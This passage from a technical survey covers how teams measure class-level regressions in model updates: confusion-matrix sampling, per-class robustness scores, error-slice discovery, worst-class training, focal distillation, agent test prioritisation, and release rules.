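The researchers write the confusion matrix as C, where Cᵢⱼ is the share of all inputs that belong to class i and receive answer j. The change is ΔC = C(new) − C(old). For the blurred birds, in percentage points, it is:

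| | Answer: mallard | Answer: gull | Answer: heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallards | +3.6 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Gulls | −1.5 | +2.7 | −1.2 |
| Herons | 0.0 | +1.8 | −1.8 |

The diagonal adds up to 4.5, the change in average accuracy. MASA estimates such a table as follows:

1. Divide the labelled inputs into groups by their true class and their difficulty, which a cheap model's confidence can indicate roughly.
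2. Send two inputs from each group to the API.
3. Calculate a priority for each group, (p/N) × (σ + (a/N)^¼), and send one random input from the group with the highest priority.
4. Update the priorities and repeat until the budget runs out.
5. Combine the groups' results, weighted by size, and subtract the old confusion matrix.

Here p is the group's share of all inputs, N is the number of its inputs already sent, and a is a constant that the researchers set to 1. The uncertainty σ is given by σ² = 1 − Σμⱼ², where μⱼ is the share of the group's inputs that receive answer j. If the API gives the same answer to every input in a group, σ is zero and a few queries are enough. The term with a keeps MASA from sending too few queries to a group just because its first few answers happened to agree. If every group's true σ were known in advance, the best number of queries for each group would be proportional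 to p × σ, and MASA approaches this allocation as the budget grows.

Chen and colleagues applied the method to APIs for speech, sentiment and facial emotions. Between the spring of 2020 and the spring of 2021, accuracy changed by more than 1% in 12 of 36 combinations of API and dataset. Most of the changes were between 1% and 3%, but the accuracy of Google's speech API on one set of spoken digits changed by more than 20%. Amazon's sentiment API improved on Yelp reviews because it recognised more of the negative ones, although it got slightly worse on positive ones. One large factor in the decline of IBM's speech API was that it labelled "four" as "five" more often.

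The researchers then counted the queries needed to estimate ΔC with an error of at most 1%, 95% of the time. The error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in all the entries. In the 12 cases with a shift, MASA needed 51% to 94% fewer queries than random sampling. The largest reduction was for Google's API on another set of spoken digits, where MASA needed 1,100 queries instead of 18,500. Sampling each class equally took almost as many queries as random sampling.

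That measure gives little weight to rare classes. If a class makes up 1% of the inputs, the API could lose 70 points of accuracy on it and confuse it with one other class, and the matrix would still change by less than 1%. MASA's allocation has the same weakness. With 200 queries for the blurred birds, the ideal allocation would send only about 28 herons, hardly more than the 20 expected in a random sample. Chen and colleagues let users weight each entry of the matrix separately. With weights that make every class count equally, about 84 of the 200 queries would go to herons. A team worried about rare classes should therefore change the default weights.

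### Scoring each class's robustness without an attack

A perturbation test covers only the perturbations that the team has chosen. Shah and colleagues designed GF-Score to estimate how large an alteration each class can withstand, using only the model's outputs on unaltered images. It extends the GREAT Score, an earlier measure that gives one number for the whole model. For an image x whose true class is y, the score is

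g(x) = √(π/2) × max(p_y − largest other p, 0),

where p_y is the model's output for the right class, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A misclassified image scores 0, and an image that the model classifies correctly with complete confidence scores about 1.25. According to Shah and colleagues, the score is a certified lower bound: any alteration that changes the answer must be at least this large. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. A class's score, Ωₖ, is the average of g(x) over its images.

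GF-Score's certificate depends on assumptions taken from the GREAT Score, including that a generative model can produce images that closely resemble real ones. It needs assumptions because two models can give identical outputs on every unaltered image and still behave differently on slightly altered ones. The scores also depend on a setting called the temperature, which makes the outputs more or less extreme without changing the model's answers. On ImageNet, the researchers' choice of temperature raised one model's score from 0.280 to 0.575, although the model was no harder to attack.

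Using the scores for ranking is safer. Across 17 models trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between their GREAT Scores and their measured accuracy under attack was 0.66 at the default temperature and 0.87 at the one Shah and colleagues chose. They chose it by comparing the scores with the models' ordinary accuracy, so this step didn't require attacks either.

Four indices summarise the differences between the K classes. Ω̄ is the mean of the class scores.

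- The Robustness Disparity Index (RDI) is the gap between the strongest and weakest class: max Ωₖ − min Ωₖ.
- The Normalized Robustness Gini Coefficient (NRGC) compares every pair of classes: ΣᵢΣⱼ|Ωᵢ − Ωⱼ| / (2K²Ω̄). It is 0 when all classes are equally robust.
- Worst-Case Class Robustness (WCR) is the weakest class's score: min Ωₖ.
- The Fairness-Penalized GREAT Score (FP-GREAT) subtracts part of the gap from the mean: Ω̄ − λ × RDI. Shah and colleagues set λ to 0.5.

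The table applies them to two of the CIFAR-10 models, under the names that the public leaderboard RobustBench gives them.

| | Augustin2020 | Wu2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean class score | 0.488 | 0.105 |
| RDI | 0.435 | 0.111 |
| NRGC | 0.142 | 0.194 |
| WCR | 0.218 | 0.047 |
| FP-GREAT | 0.271 | 0.049 |

By RDI, Wu2020 is the most even across classes of the 17 models and Augustin2020 is the least. But the strongest class in Wu2020 scores only 0.158, which is lower than the weakest class in Augustin2020. When a model scores low on every class, the gap between its classes is also small. NRGC divides by the mean score, which reverses the order of the two models. A team that publishes RDI should therefore publish WCR as well.

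"Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 models and "dog" in the other four, while "automobile" was the strongest in ten. Two of five ImageNet models had at least one class with a score of zero. With 1,000 images in each of ten classes, the researchers' formula gives a sampling error margin of ±0.069 for each class score and therefore about ±0.14 for RDI. Three of the 17 models had an RDI below 0.14, so sampling error could account for the differences between their classes.

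### Pairing each input with its perturbed copy

A team can also compare a single model version's outputs on the original and perturbed copies of each input, which reveals changes that accuracy misses. For example, if a product sends answers below a confidence threshold to a person, blurring an image can push the model's confidence in a correct answer below that threshold. The product then sends that answer to a person instead of using it, although accuracy stays the same.

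Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, worked out what a team can still infer if it has kept all the answers and confidences but not the record of which copies come from the same image. The old bird classifier was right on 80 of the 100 original herons and 66 of the blurred ones. It must therefore have been right on both versions of at least 46 herons (80 + 66 − 100) and at most 66.

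Suppose the product accepted 70 of the 80 right answers on the original herons and rejected 30 of the 66 right answers on the blurred ones. Anywhere from 0 to 30 herons could then have gone from accepted to rejected while the model's answer stayed right. If the team also knows that the model was right about 60 herons both times, the minimum rises to 14. At most 10 of those 60 were rejected before blurring and at most 36 were accepted after it, so at least 14 went from accepted to rejected.

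Wei and colleagues proved that if a team already knows how many inputs in each class were right both times, it can't narrow the bounds on this quantity any further by also counting the inputs that became wrong, became right, kept the same wrong answer or changed from one wrong answer to another. The same holds for the average fall in the right answer's probability among inputs that stayed right.

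It does not hold for the more dangerous case in which the product accepts a right answer for the original and a wrong one for the perturbed copy. There, the detailed counts narrowed the bounds in 195 of 450 combinations of model and test condition. A team that can store an identifier with each answer should, because it then needs no bounds. Wei and colleagues disclose that language models helped them develop and check their proofs, and that no independent human team has replicated their checks.

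The researchers also used paired results to choose which images to test physically. A physical test, such as photographing a printed picture under different lighting, takes much longer than blurring a file. They applied 18 artificial corruptions to each image that a model had classified correctly, averaged the probability the model assigned to the right class, and tested the images with the lowest averages first. They tried this with 44 classifiers on 500 images that other researchers had photographed again from screens and from prints.

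| How the researchers chose 20% of the images | Failures found, screens | Failures found, prints |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average under artificial corruption | 67% | 45% |
| Lowest average under milder changes, such as in geometry or brightness | 60% | 37% |
| Lowest confidence on the original image | 58% | 36% |

A random fifth of the images would contain about 20% of the failures. These results are for mild conditions. Under the most extreme print conditions, the ranking was hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51.

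Wei and colleagues then replaced each image's score with that of another image from the same class. Under mild conditions, the AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.55 for screens and from about 0.80 to 0.58 for prints. Most of the useful information was therefore about the particular image, and its class alone was a weak predictor of whether it would fail.

### When a class is too coarse

A class average can hide poor performance on a subgroup, such as mallards in flight. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named this problem hidden stratification in their 2019 work on medical images. The label "collapsed lung", for example, covers both untreated patients and patients who already have a chest drain. A model could learn to recognise the drain, score well on the class and still miss the untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

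Skin tone can define such a slice too. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 finding by Daneshjou and colleagues that leading skin-lesion classifiers performed noticeably worse on darker skin. Researchers could measure this gap because somebody had recorded skin tone. A team without such records needs slice discovery to find the gap.

One approach is to describe every image first and then look for descriptions that go with errors. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses GPT to list attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, such as an animal's pose or the sharpness of the picture. GPT then gives each image one tag for every attribute. The program goes through combinations of tags, starting with single tags and adding one at a time. Adding a tag can never increase the number of matching images, so once a combination matches fewer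 than ten, the program can skip every longer combination that contains it. For combinations of four tags, this was 510 times faster than checking them all.

HiBug2 counts a combination of tags as an error slice if accuracy on it is at least 20 points below the model's overall accuracy. In a test on five kinds of bear, including teddy bears, it found 1,086 three-tag error slices for the classifier ResNet18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP. In one, ResNet18 confused empty-handed white teddy bears with polar bears. The slices overlap heavily, so ResNet18 does not have 1,086 separate faults. Chen and colleagues reported no score for HiBug2 against known slices and argued that error slices have no ground truth, because people describe the same images in different ways.

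CB-SLICE takes its descriptions from the model. It requires a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that people can understand, such as "webbed feet", and then chooses a label from those predictions alone. CB-SLICE looks at the images that the model got wrong and estimates how much each concept affected the answer:

T = (1 − c) × D(y₀ ‖ y) + c × D(y₁ ‖ y).

Here c is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and y is the model's probabilities for the labels. Setting the concept to absent changes y to y₀, and setting it to present changes y to y₁. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The program keeps the concepts with the highest average T for each class and groups images with similar values for these concepts. It describes each group by the concepts that most affect which images belong to it.

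Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets with known weak slices. In Waterbirds, for example, most training photographs show land birds on land and water birds on water, so models tend to fail when the backgrounds are swapped. The researchers matched each known slice with the most similar discovered slice. In the table, the first percentage is the share of the discovered slice's ten most typical images that belong to the known slice, and the second is the same share for all the discovered slice's images. Domino is an older method that groups images by their content and the model's mistakes.

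| Dataset | Known weak slices | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land birds on water, water birds on land | 62% / 24% | 25% / 25% | 83% / 76% |
| CelebA | Blond men, women with heavy makeup | 64% / 53% | 40% / 39% | 84% / 66% |
| MetaShift | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 86% / 40% | 50% / 44% | 91% / 86% |
| MNIST-Sum | Two ones that are not red, two twos | 41% / 2% | 50% / 56% | 100% / 95% |

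CB-SLICE did best on all four, but the test favoured it because the attributes that define the known slices, such as the background in Waterbirds and the colour red in MNIST-Sum, were among the concepts its model had learned. It would not have this advantage with a weakness that its list of concepts doesn't cover. CB-SLICE's developers also ran HiBug2 themselves, and a team more familiar with HiBug2 might have got better results from it.

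On a different benchmark, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, compared four other methods. For the best of them, 47% to 61% of the ten most typical images belonged to the known slice, depending on the kind of slice. They also criticise this way of scoring because it counts only slices that somebody has already labelled. For example, CB-SLICE found a group of images in MNIST-Sum in which the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2, a useful finding that did not count towards its score.

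### Weak slices found by chance

As with OODSelect, some of the weaknesses that a search finds may be due to chance. HiBug2 would call a ten-image slice an error slice if the model got five or fewer images right. A model that is right 78% of the time on every kind of image, which is about the accuracy of HiBug2's ResNet18, would do that badly by chance on 4.8% of such slices. Among 10,000 of them, about 480 would look like weaknesses although none was real. Nobody knows how many of HiBug2's 1,086 slices arose this way, but larger slices are less likely to be flagged by chance.

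*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposed a procedure called JANUS for deciding which patterns to report. It starts with a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, that the team fixes before it sees the errors. The team splits its examples into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property, it calculates the lift, which is the error rate on examples with the property minus the error rate on the rest.

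JANUS then makes decoys by shuffling a property's yes and no labels at random among the discovery examples. A decoy applies to as many examples as the real property but has no genuine connection with the errors, so its lift shows what chance can produce. Suppose there are L real properties and K decoys. For a threshold τ, let R(τ) and D(τ) be the numbers of real properties and decoys whose lift is at least τ in either direction. The estimated share of false findings among the selected properties is

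(L/K) × D(τ) / R(τ).

For example, suppose that 8 of 40 properties and 4 of 200 decoys have a lift of at least 20 points. If 2% of decoys pass by luck, about 0.8 of the 40 real properties should too, which is 10% of the 8 that passed. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this estimated share is at most 10%. It confirms a selected property only if the lift in the holdout set has the same direction and is at least 10 points.

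Repantis and colleagues tested JANUS on the errors of a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They built a test in which the model had to find a code in a set of tables, with one lookup needed for some questions and three for others. The model answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. JANUS confirmed six of ten properties. Five were versions of the difficulty the researchers had built in, the number of lookups. The error rate was 65.0% on questions with three lookups and 7.5% on those with one. The sixth property was a lower error rate when the relevant rows came late in the tables.

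No candidate weakness passed JANUS's checks on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2. SliceLine, an established search method, had found groups there with error rates of 55% to 57% and 85% to 93%. In a further analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 candidate properties had a lift of at least 10 points in the discovery set, but only one of those passed a threshold set by decoys. Its lift fell from 36 points in the discovery set to 5 in the holdout set, so JANUS rejected it too.

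Decoys were no better than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical correction. For each property, the procedure calculates the probability that chance alone would produce so large a lift, and it requires stronger evidence when more properties are tested. With the same 10% limit and the same holdout check, it confirmed the same six properties and nothing on the benchmarks. When the researchers shuffled the errors so that every finding had to be false, JANUS still confirmed at least one property in 8.5% of trials on LongBench v2, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced JANUS's rate to about 4%. A team that already uses a standard correction has little reason to replace it with decoys, but it should adopt the fixed list and the holdout set.

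Because it is this cautious, JANUS misses many real weaknesses. In simulations with the same sample sizes, it confirmed a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 points for the first two tests, and 46 for LongBench v2, for JANUS to have an 80% chance of confirming it. These simulations assumed that half of the examples had the property, and a difference in a rare slice would be harder to confirm.

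JANUS checks one model at a time, but a team could use it on an update by counting negative flips instead of errors. Repantis and colleagues did not test this. A team that already suspects a particular slice, such as mallards in flight, can skip the search by collecting new photographs and making a single comparison between flying mallards and other mallards. If accuracy is 40% on flying mallards and 70% on the others, about 40 photographs of each would usually be enough to show the gap.

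## Using the results to improve the next version

A team that has found a weakness can give the weak class more weight in training, add examples of it, or penalise the new model for errors on inputs the old model got right. Each of these usually lowers accuracy elsewhere, but the drop can be small, as it was when Kirichenko and colleagues adjusted the cropping for 50 ImageNet classes.

### Giving the weak class more weight

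Ordinary training gives each class a weight equal to its share of the data. *WAT* (Li and Liu, 2023) tested the effect of giving one class more weight. The experiment used CIFAR-10 and TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so each would normally have a weight of 0.10. Li and Liu changed the weight of the weakest class and divided the remainder equally among the other nine.

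Raising that weight from 0.05 to 0.15 increased worst-class accuracy under attack by 23.1% and lowered the average by 0.09%. Part of that gain came from correcting a low starting weight, since 0.05 is half of an equal share. Raising the weight further to 0.25 lowered both accuracies, presumably because the other classes then had too little weight and one of them became the worst. Li and Liu don't specify whether the 23.1% is in percentage points or relative to the starting accuracy.

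Since the best weights are hard to guess, they developed worst-class adversarial training (WAT), which adjusts them during training:

1. Give equal weights to the loss on each class and to the average loss over all classes.
2. Train the model for one epoch, which is one pass through the training data.
3. Measure the loss on each class, and the average loss, using validation examples that the model doesn't train on.
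4. Recalculate the weights and return to the second step.

The new weight is

wₖ = e^(ηSₖ) / Σⱼ e^(ηSⱼ),

where Sₖ is the sum of the validation losses on class k so far, and η controls how fast the weights change. Suppose that η is 0.1 and that one class's loss is 0.4 higher than another's in every epoch. After 10 epochs the weaker class has 1.5 times the weight of the stronger one, and after 50 epochs it has 7.4 times the weight.

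This rule comes from the theory of repeated games, which Li and Liu used to prove a limit on the worst class's loss. Under certain assumptions, each class's loss is, in at least one epoch, no higher than the weighted average loss over the whole training plus ln(K + 1)/(Tη), where K is the number of classes and T the number of epochs. With 10 classes, 100 epochs and η = 0.1, the extra term is 0.24. But this may happen in a different epoch for each class, so the proof doesn't guarantee that any single version is good on every class.

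The method worked fairly well in practice. The table compares it with TRADES and with earlier methods by Xu and colleagues and by Benz and colleagues, all tested against AutoAttack.

| Method | Average, no attack | Worst class, no attack | Average under attack | Worst class under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.1% | 64.6% | 48.6% | 21.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | 80.7% | 71.4% | 45.9% | 26.1% |
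| Benz and colleagues | 76.3% | 67.1% | 40.3% | 29.2% |
| WAT | 81.0% | 69.5% | 46.0% | 30.1% |

WAT scored 8.4 points higher than TRADES on the worst class under attack, but its average accuracy was 2.6 points lower. Its worst-class lead over Benz and colleagues' method was 0.9 points, or nine of the 1,000 test photographs in a class, which could be luck, but its average was nearly six points higher. When Li and Liu raised η from 0.1 to 0.5, the worst class gained only one more point and the average fell by two.

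They also proposed a single score for such trade-offs, the relative gain in worst-class accuracy minus the relative loss in average accuracy. This score can mislead when the worst class starts near zero. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 test photographs per class, one of the earlier methods raised worst-class accuracy under one attack from 1% to 2%, a gain of one photograph, and lowered the average by 2.5 points. It scored 0.90, far above WAT's 0.33 in the table's test. A team would do better to set separate limits on the average and the worst class.

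### Adding matching examples

If a model fails on a group because it was trained on too few examples, the obvious remedy is to collect more. Chen and colleagues, who developed the slice-discovery method HiBug2, tried this on a classifier of bears and teddy bears that correctly classified only half of the images of white, sitting teddy bears. They found 20 more images of that kind and trained the model on them for another 20 epochs.

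| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| White, sitting teddy bears | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| Images in slices that share one of the two features | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Images in slices that share neither | 82.9% | 79.1% |

The improvement on related images suggests that overlapping slices partly reflect the same fault, so repairing one may help the others. But the model got worse on unrelated images, which Chen and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the 20 new images. If 2% of a product's images matched the slice, 28% shared one of its two features and 70% shared neither, the repair would lower average accuracy by about 1.3 points.

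The percentages in the first row could also come from a slice of only 16 images, with 8 correct before the repair and 14 after. This was one repair of one slice, so it illustrates the trade-off but doesn't show how large it usually is.

A second experiment was larger and used separate images for finding the slices, repairing the model and testing the result. Chen and colleagues added 500 images from the bear classifier's worst slices to its training data and compared this with adding 500 random images. Over five runs, average accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9% with the targeted images and to 81.7% with the random ones, so more than half of the gain from targeted images came from having more data. For a model that detects objects in street scenes, random images raised the score only from 0.651 to 0.655, while targeted images raised it to 0.683. These figures are averages over all test images,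 so they don't show how much the weak slices gained.

When the validation set has no examples of a weakness, the team has to guess where to look. Chen and colleagues either replaced one feature of a known error slice with a similar one or asked GPT to suggest difficult combinations. The bear classifier's performance was 18.4% below its overall level on the slices GPT suggested and 7.6% below it on those made by replacing a feature. A team can use such guesses to decide which images to collect before users report a failure.

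### Real and synthetic recordings of rare driving events

Rare road situations are expensive to record with the full set of cameras that a driving model needs, and many recordings come from a single forward-facing dashboard camera. In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed a system that generates the missing views. It uses the front video to estimate the car's movement and the distance to everything visible, then projects the visible parts of the scene into the other cameras' views. A video generator fills in the rest. The rare events are still real, because only the additional views are synthetic.

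The researchers used these recordings to train Alpamayo R1, NVIDIA's driving model, and tested it on rare events in a simulator that redraws the scene as the car moves. In the table, "random" means 10,000 randomly chosen driving recordings. The training in the two columns to its right also included them. Higher scores are better.

| Event | No extra training | Random | Random and real rare | Random and synthetic rare |
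|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex intersections | 0.457 | 0.659 | 0.743 | 0.747 |
| Cyclists | 0.534 | 0.670 | 0.688 | 0.662 |
| Uncommon vehicles | 0.575 | 0.733 | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Work zones | 0.683 | 0.936 | 0.938 | 0.935 |
| Average | 0.534 | 0.716 | 0.764 | 0.748 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the rise from 0.534 to 0.748 with synthetic data, but 85% of that rise came from the random recordings. Adding synthetic rare data to those recordings raised the average score, but the only improvement was at complex intersections. Scores for cyclists and uncommon vehicles were slightly lower than with random data alone. Real rare data improved scores for all four kinds of event, though only barely for work zones.

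These differences may be unreliable because the test was small. The researchers describe 53 events, but their published averages and collision rates fit a test of only 18: eight at intersections, six with uncommon vehicles, two with cyclists and two in work zones. If that is right, the apparent harm to cyclists rests on two events. The test also contained no ordinary driving, so it can't show whether the extra training made the model worse at ordinary driving.

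Adding rare data can improve a model on some classes and make it worse on others. When the researchers added synthetic views made from a public Waymo dataset, scores for cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones improved, but the score for complex intersections fell from 0.747 to 0.699. It fell by about as much with real views, so the video generator probably didn't cause the drop. Liu and colleagues point out that the label "complex intersection" covers different situations in the two collections. NVIDIA's data included 62 examples of a police officer or worker directing traffic, while Waymo's had none. A team that collects data by class name may therefore miss the situations within a class where its model fails.

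### Keeping the old model's right answers

Extra weight and extra data are meant to correct mistakes, but they don't stop the new model from making different ones. Yan and colleagues designed positive-congruent training to limit negative flips directly. The most successful version for a single model, focal distillation, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

penalty = Σᵢ [α + β × 1(old model right on xᵢ)] × D(new(xᵢ), old(xᵢ)).

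D measures how far apart the two models' outputs are, for instance as half the squared distance between their scores across all classes. The bracket weights this difference by α on every training example, plus a further β on examples the old model got right. With β = 0, this is ordinary distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, including its mistakes. A positive β puts more weight on imitating the old model's correct answers.

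The researchers tested several approaches by training the same design twice on the same data. They used ImageNet and a research collection of iNaturalist photographs. Both the old and the new version were ensembles, which are groups of models whose outputs are averaged.

| Method | ImageNet: error rate | ImageNet: negative flips | iNaturalist: error rate | iNaturalist: negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
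| Ordinary retraining | 30.29% | 6.44% | 41.06% | 7.77% |
| More weight on examples the old model got right | 29.34% | 5.72% | 45.47% | 11.07% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% | 41.78% | 2.71% |
| Ensembles | 25.98% | 1.70% | 35.42% | 2.01% |

Focal distillation removed about two thirds of the negative flips but raised the error rate by 0.2 points on ImageNet and 0.7 on iNaturalist. Giving more weight to the examples that the old model got right was far less effective, and on iNaturalist it increased both negative flips and the error rate. The ensembles did best but had about 16 times as many parameters as a single model, which would make them expensive to run.

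Focal distillation can also reduce positive flips, a drawback that the error rates don't show. The old ImageNet model had an error rate of 30.24%, so positive flips must have fallen from about 6.4% of the photographs with ordinary retraining to about 2.1%. The new model became more like the old one in both its successes and its failures. It had no new data or better design to benefit from in this test, but in a real update the same penalty might hold back some of the improvement the team wants.

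Weight interpolation works after training. The team blends the two models' weights,

θ = (1 − a) × θ(old) + a × θ(new),

and tests several values of a between 0 and 1. At a = 0 it has the old model and no flips, and at a = 1 it has the new one. It can then choose the blend with the fewest negative flips among those that are accurate enough. This costs little, and users still run a single model. However, both models must have the same design, and the new one should start from the old one's weights, because a blend of two separately trained networks usually performs badly.

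Angioni and colleagues' robustness-congruent training applies the same idea to attacks. It trains the new model on attacked inputs and penalises it for losing robustness on those that the old model withstood. Margin-preserving training, from November 2025, is meant for updates that add classes. The updated model can mislabel a photograph of an old class if a new class scores even slightly higher, so the method adjusts the scores during training to keep a larger margin between old and new classes. Because too large a margin would make the new classes hard to recognise, the model also learns from a separately trained model without this restriction.

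None of these methods separates useful old answers from lucky ones, and the team still has to count how many answers flipped between versions in each rare class.

### Choosing what to retest

Testing can be expensive when the product is an agent that works on each task for many steps. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, proposed a way to decide which tests to rerun first after a change. They applied it to an agent that repairs faults in software, using 500 problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. CASPER works as follows:

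1. Run the old system on all the tests and keep its logs.
2. Describe each run by ten measurements, such as the share of steps the agent spent testing its repair and how many of the right files it edited.
3. Divide the tests into slices of roughly 5 to 20 with similar measurements and, as far as possible, the same result.
4. Train a simple model to predict success from the measurements.
5. After a change, run one to four tests from each slice on the new system.
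6. Rank the slices. Those that appear to have got worse come first, and within each category the slices with the largest change in predicted success come first.

The team then reruns whole slices, starting at the top of the list, until it runs out of time or money. Muse and colleagues evaluated the method on four changes for which they had complete results from both versions.

| Change | Problems solved | Slices with more failures |
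|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% → 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% → 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| New wording of the instructions for submitting a repair | 56.4% → 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for the agent's commands | 37.8% → 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Even the change that raised the success rate by almost 25 points left a fifth of the slices with more failures. These counts probably exaggerate the damage, because a single additional failure was enough for a slice to count as worse. CASPER also groups tests that had the same result under the old system. A slice in which the old system passed every test can't improve, so any random variation there looks like a decline.

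With 52 slices, the first look at the new system takes between 52 and 208 of the 500 tests. If a team runs one test per slice and then the remaining tests in the ten highest-ranked slices, it runs about 140 tests, over 70% fewer than the full set. But it can find at most 10 of the 13 slices that got worse in the first row, and fewer if the ranking is imperfect.

Muse and colleagues report that CASPER found such slices earlier than a random order did, for every change and testing budget they tried. A random order is a weak baseline because it ignores the results CASPER already has from running at least one test in every slice. A stronger baseline would rank the slices by the number of new failures in the same sample. CASPER is most useful for quick checks during development. Before a release, the team should still run every test for the classes it has promised to protect.

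### A release rule

The team has to decide how much decline it will accept before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to excuse whatever the new version does. For the bird classifier that confused blurred herons with gulls, it might adopt the following rule, with invented limits:

1. Average accuracy must not fall.
2. For every class, the test must rule out a fall of more than 5 points with 95% confidence.
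3. Negative flips must not exceed 5% of all inputs or 10% of any class.

The second limit applies to every class because a limit on worst-class accuracy alone would let accuracy on a stronger class fall until that class became the worst. It also requires evidence that accuracy has not fallen by a large amount. If a release were blocked only after a statistically significant decline, the rule would be easiest to pass with a tiny test set, because a real decline would rarely reach significance.

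If a class has n test inputs, b negative flips and c positive flips, the largest plausible fall is

(b − c)/n + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The first term is the measured fall, and the second allows for chance. Suppose the team takes 400 new blurred photographs of each species and uses them to test the old version, the first update and a repaired version trained on more blurred photographs of herons. Mallards make up 60% of use, gulls 30% and herons 10%.

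| Blurred photographs | Old | First update | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallards | 80% | 86% | 84% |
| Gulls | 72% | 81% | 78% |
| Herons | 66% | 50% | 67% |
| Average, weighted by use | 76.2% | 80.9% | 80.5% |
| Negative flips: mallards, gulls, herons | – | 4%, 4%, 21% | 3%, 4%, 7% |
| Negative flips, weighted by use | – | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| Largest plausible fall for herons | – | 20.0 points | none above 2.2 points |

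The first update has the highest average accuracy but breaks the limits on classes and on negative flips. Among the 400 herons, it has 84 negative flips and 20 positive ones. The repaired version has 28 negative flips and 32 positive ones, and it passes all three tests, though its average accuracy is 0.4 points lower than the first update's. The team would apply the same rule to sharp photographs.

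With only 100 herons and almost the same flip rates, 7 negative and 8 positive, the largest plausible fall in accuracy would be 5.4 points. The repaired version would fail, although nothing suggests that it is worse. If 15% of a class's inputs flip and its true accuracy is unchanged, the team needs about 370 examples for an 80% chance of passing. Even then, a model with 20 unchanged classes would pass on all of them only about 1% of the time. A team with many classes therefore needs larger samples or a second test, on new inputs, for any class that narrowly fails. iNaturalist could not do this for tens of thousands of species, but it could test a few hundred that matter most and group the others.

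The limit on flips also has to be realistic. Ordinary retraining on ImageNet caused 6.44% negative flips in Yan and colleagues' test, so a 5% limit would have blocked an equally accurate model unless the team used something like focal distillation. If no version passes, the team can keep the old model or send only the riskiest inputs back to it. In Sheng and Lu's tests, however, sending inputs back fixed well under half of the flips.

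### When a tracked slice becomes a training target

Once a team starts training a model to improve on a slice, the model's score on that slice may rise faster than its performance for users. The model might learn the particular photographs or the artificial blur that the testers use, without getting better at real photographs taken out of focus.

Repeated testing causes a similar problem even if the model never trains on the test set. Suppose a team tries ten ineffective repairs, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the chances are independent, at least one will pass about 40% of the time. Chen and colleagues measured their repair of the teddy-bear slice on the same validation set they had used to find it, so part of that slice's improvement may also be due to luck.

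The remedy is to use separate examples for finding weaknesses, repairing them and deciding on a release. This also applies to WAT, which uses validation losses to set the training weights, so those losses are no longer an independent check. The people who train the model should not see the individual release examples, and the team should replace those examples after they have influenced several decisions.

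Using different files for training and testing is not enough if their contents are closely related. Liu and colleagues tested their video generator on later moments from streets it had trained on, and on streets it had never seen. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when generated images are closer to real ones, was 15.33 on familiar streets and 13.28 on new ones for the left-hand camera. It was also higher on familiar streets for the other four cameras. The two tests used different clips, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference. A team should still keep all photographs from one visitor, or all clips from one street, together in either the training set or the test set.

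Whenever the team replaces the release set, it has to run the old model on the new set too. It should also keep some examples of weaknesses it has already fixed, since a later update can bring them back.

### Trials on live systems

There is very little evidence on whether these repairs help the users of a deployed product. Li and Liu, Chen and colleagues, and Yan and colleagues tested their repairs on stored images, and Liu and colleagues used a simulator. Muse and colleagues came somewhat closer to practice by taking both instruction changes from the agent's real revision history, but they tested them on benchmark problems. Waymo deployed its school bus fix to its whole fleet, but its cars continued to pass stopped buses afterwards.

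A company could test a repaired classifier by running it in the background on live inputs while users still receive the old model's answers. This gives paired results and puts nobody at risk, but the team has to find the rare inputs and get them labeled. The company could instead give the new version to a small share of users. If a product receives ten million inputs a week and 1% of them go to the new version, that version will see a class that makes up one input in a thousand about 100 times a week, so the team would need about a month to collect 400 examples.

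Running a new version in the background works less well for a robotaxi or an agent. The new version's actions would change what happens next, and a recording of the old version doesn't include those changes.
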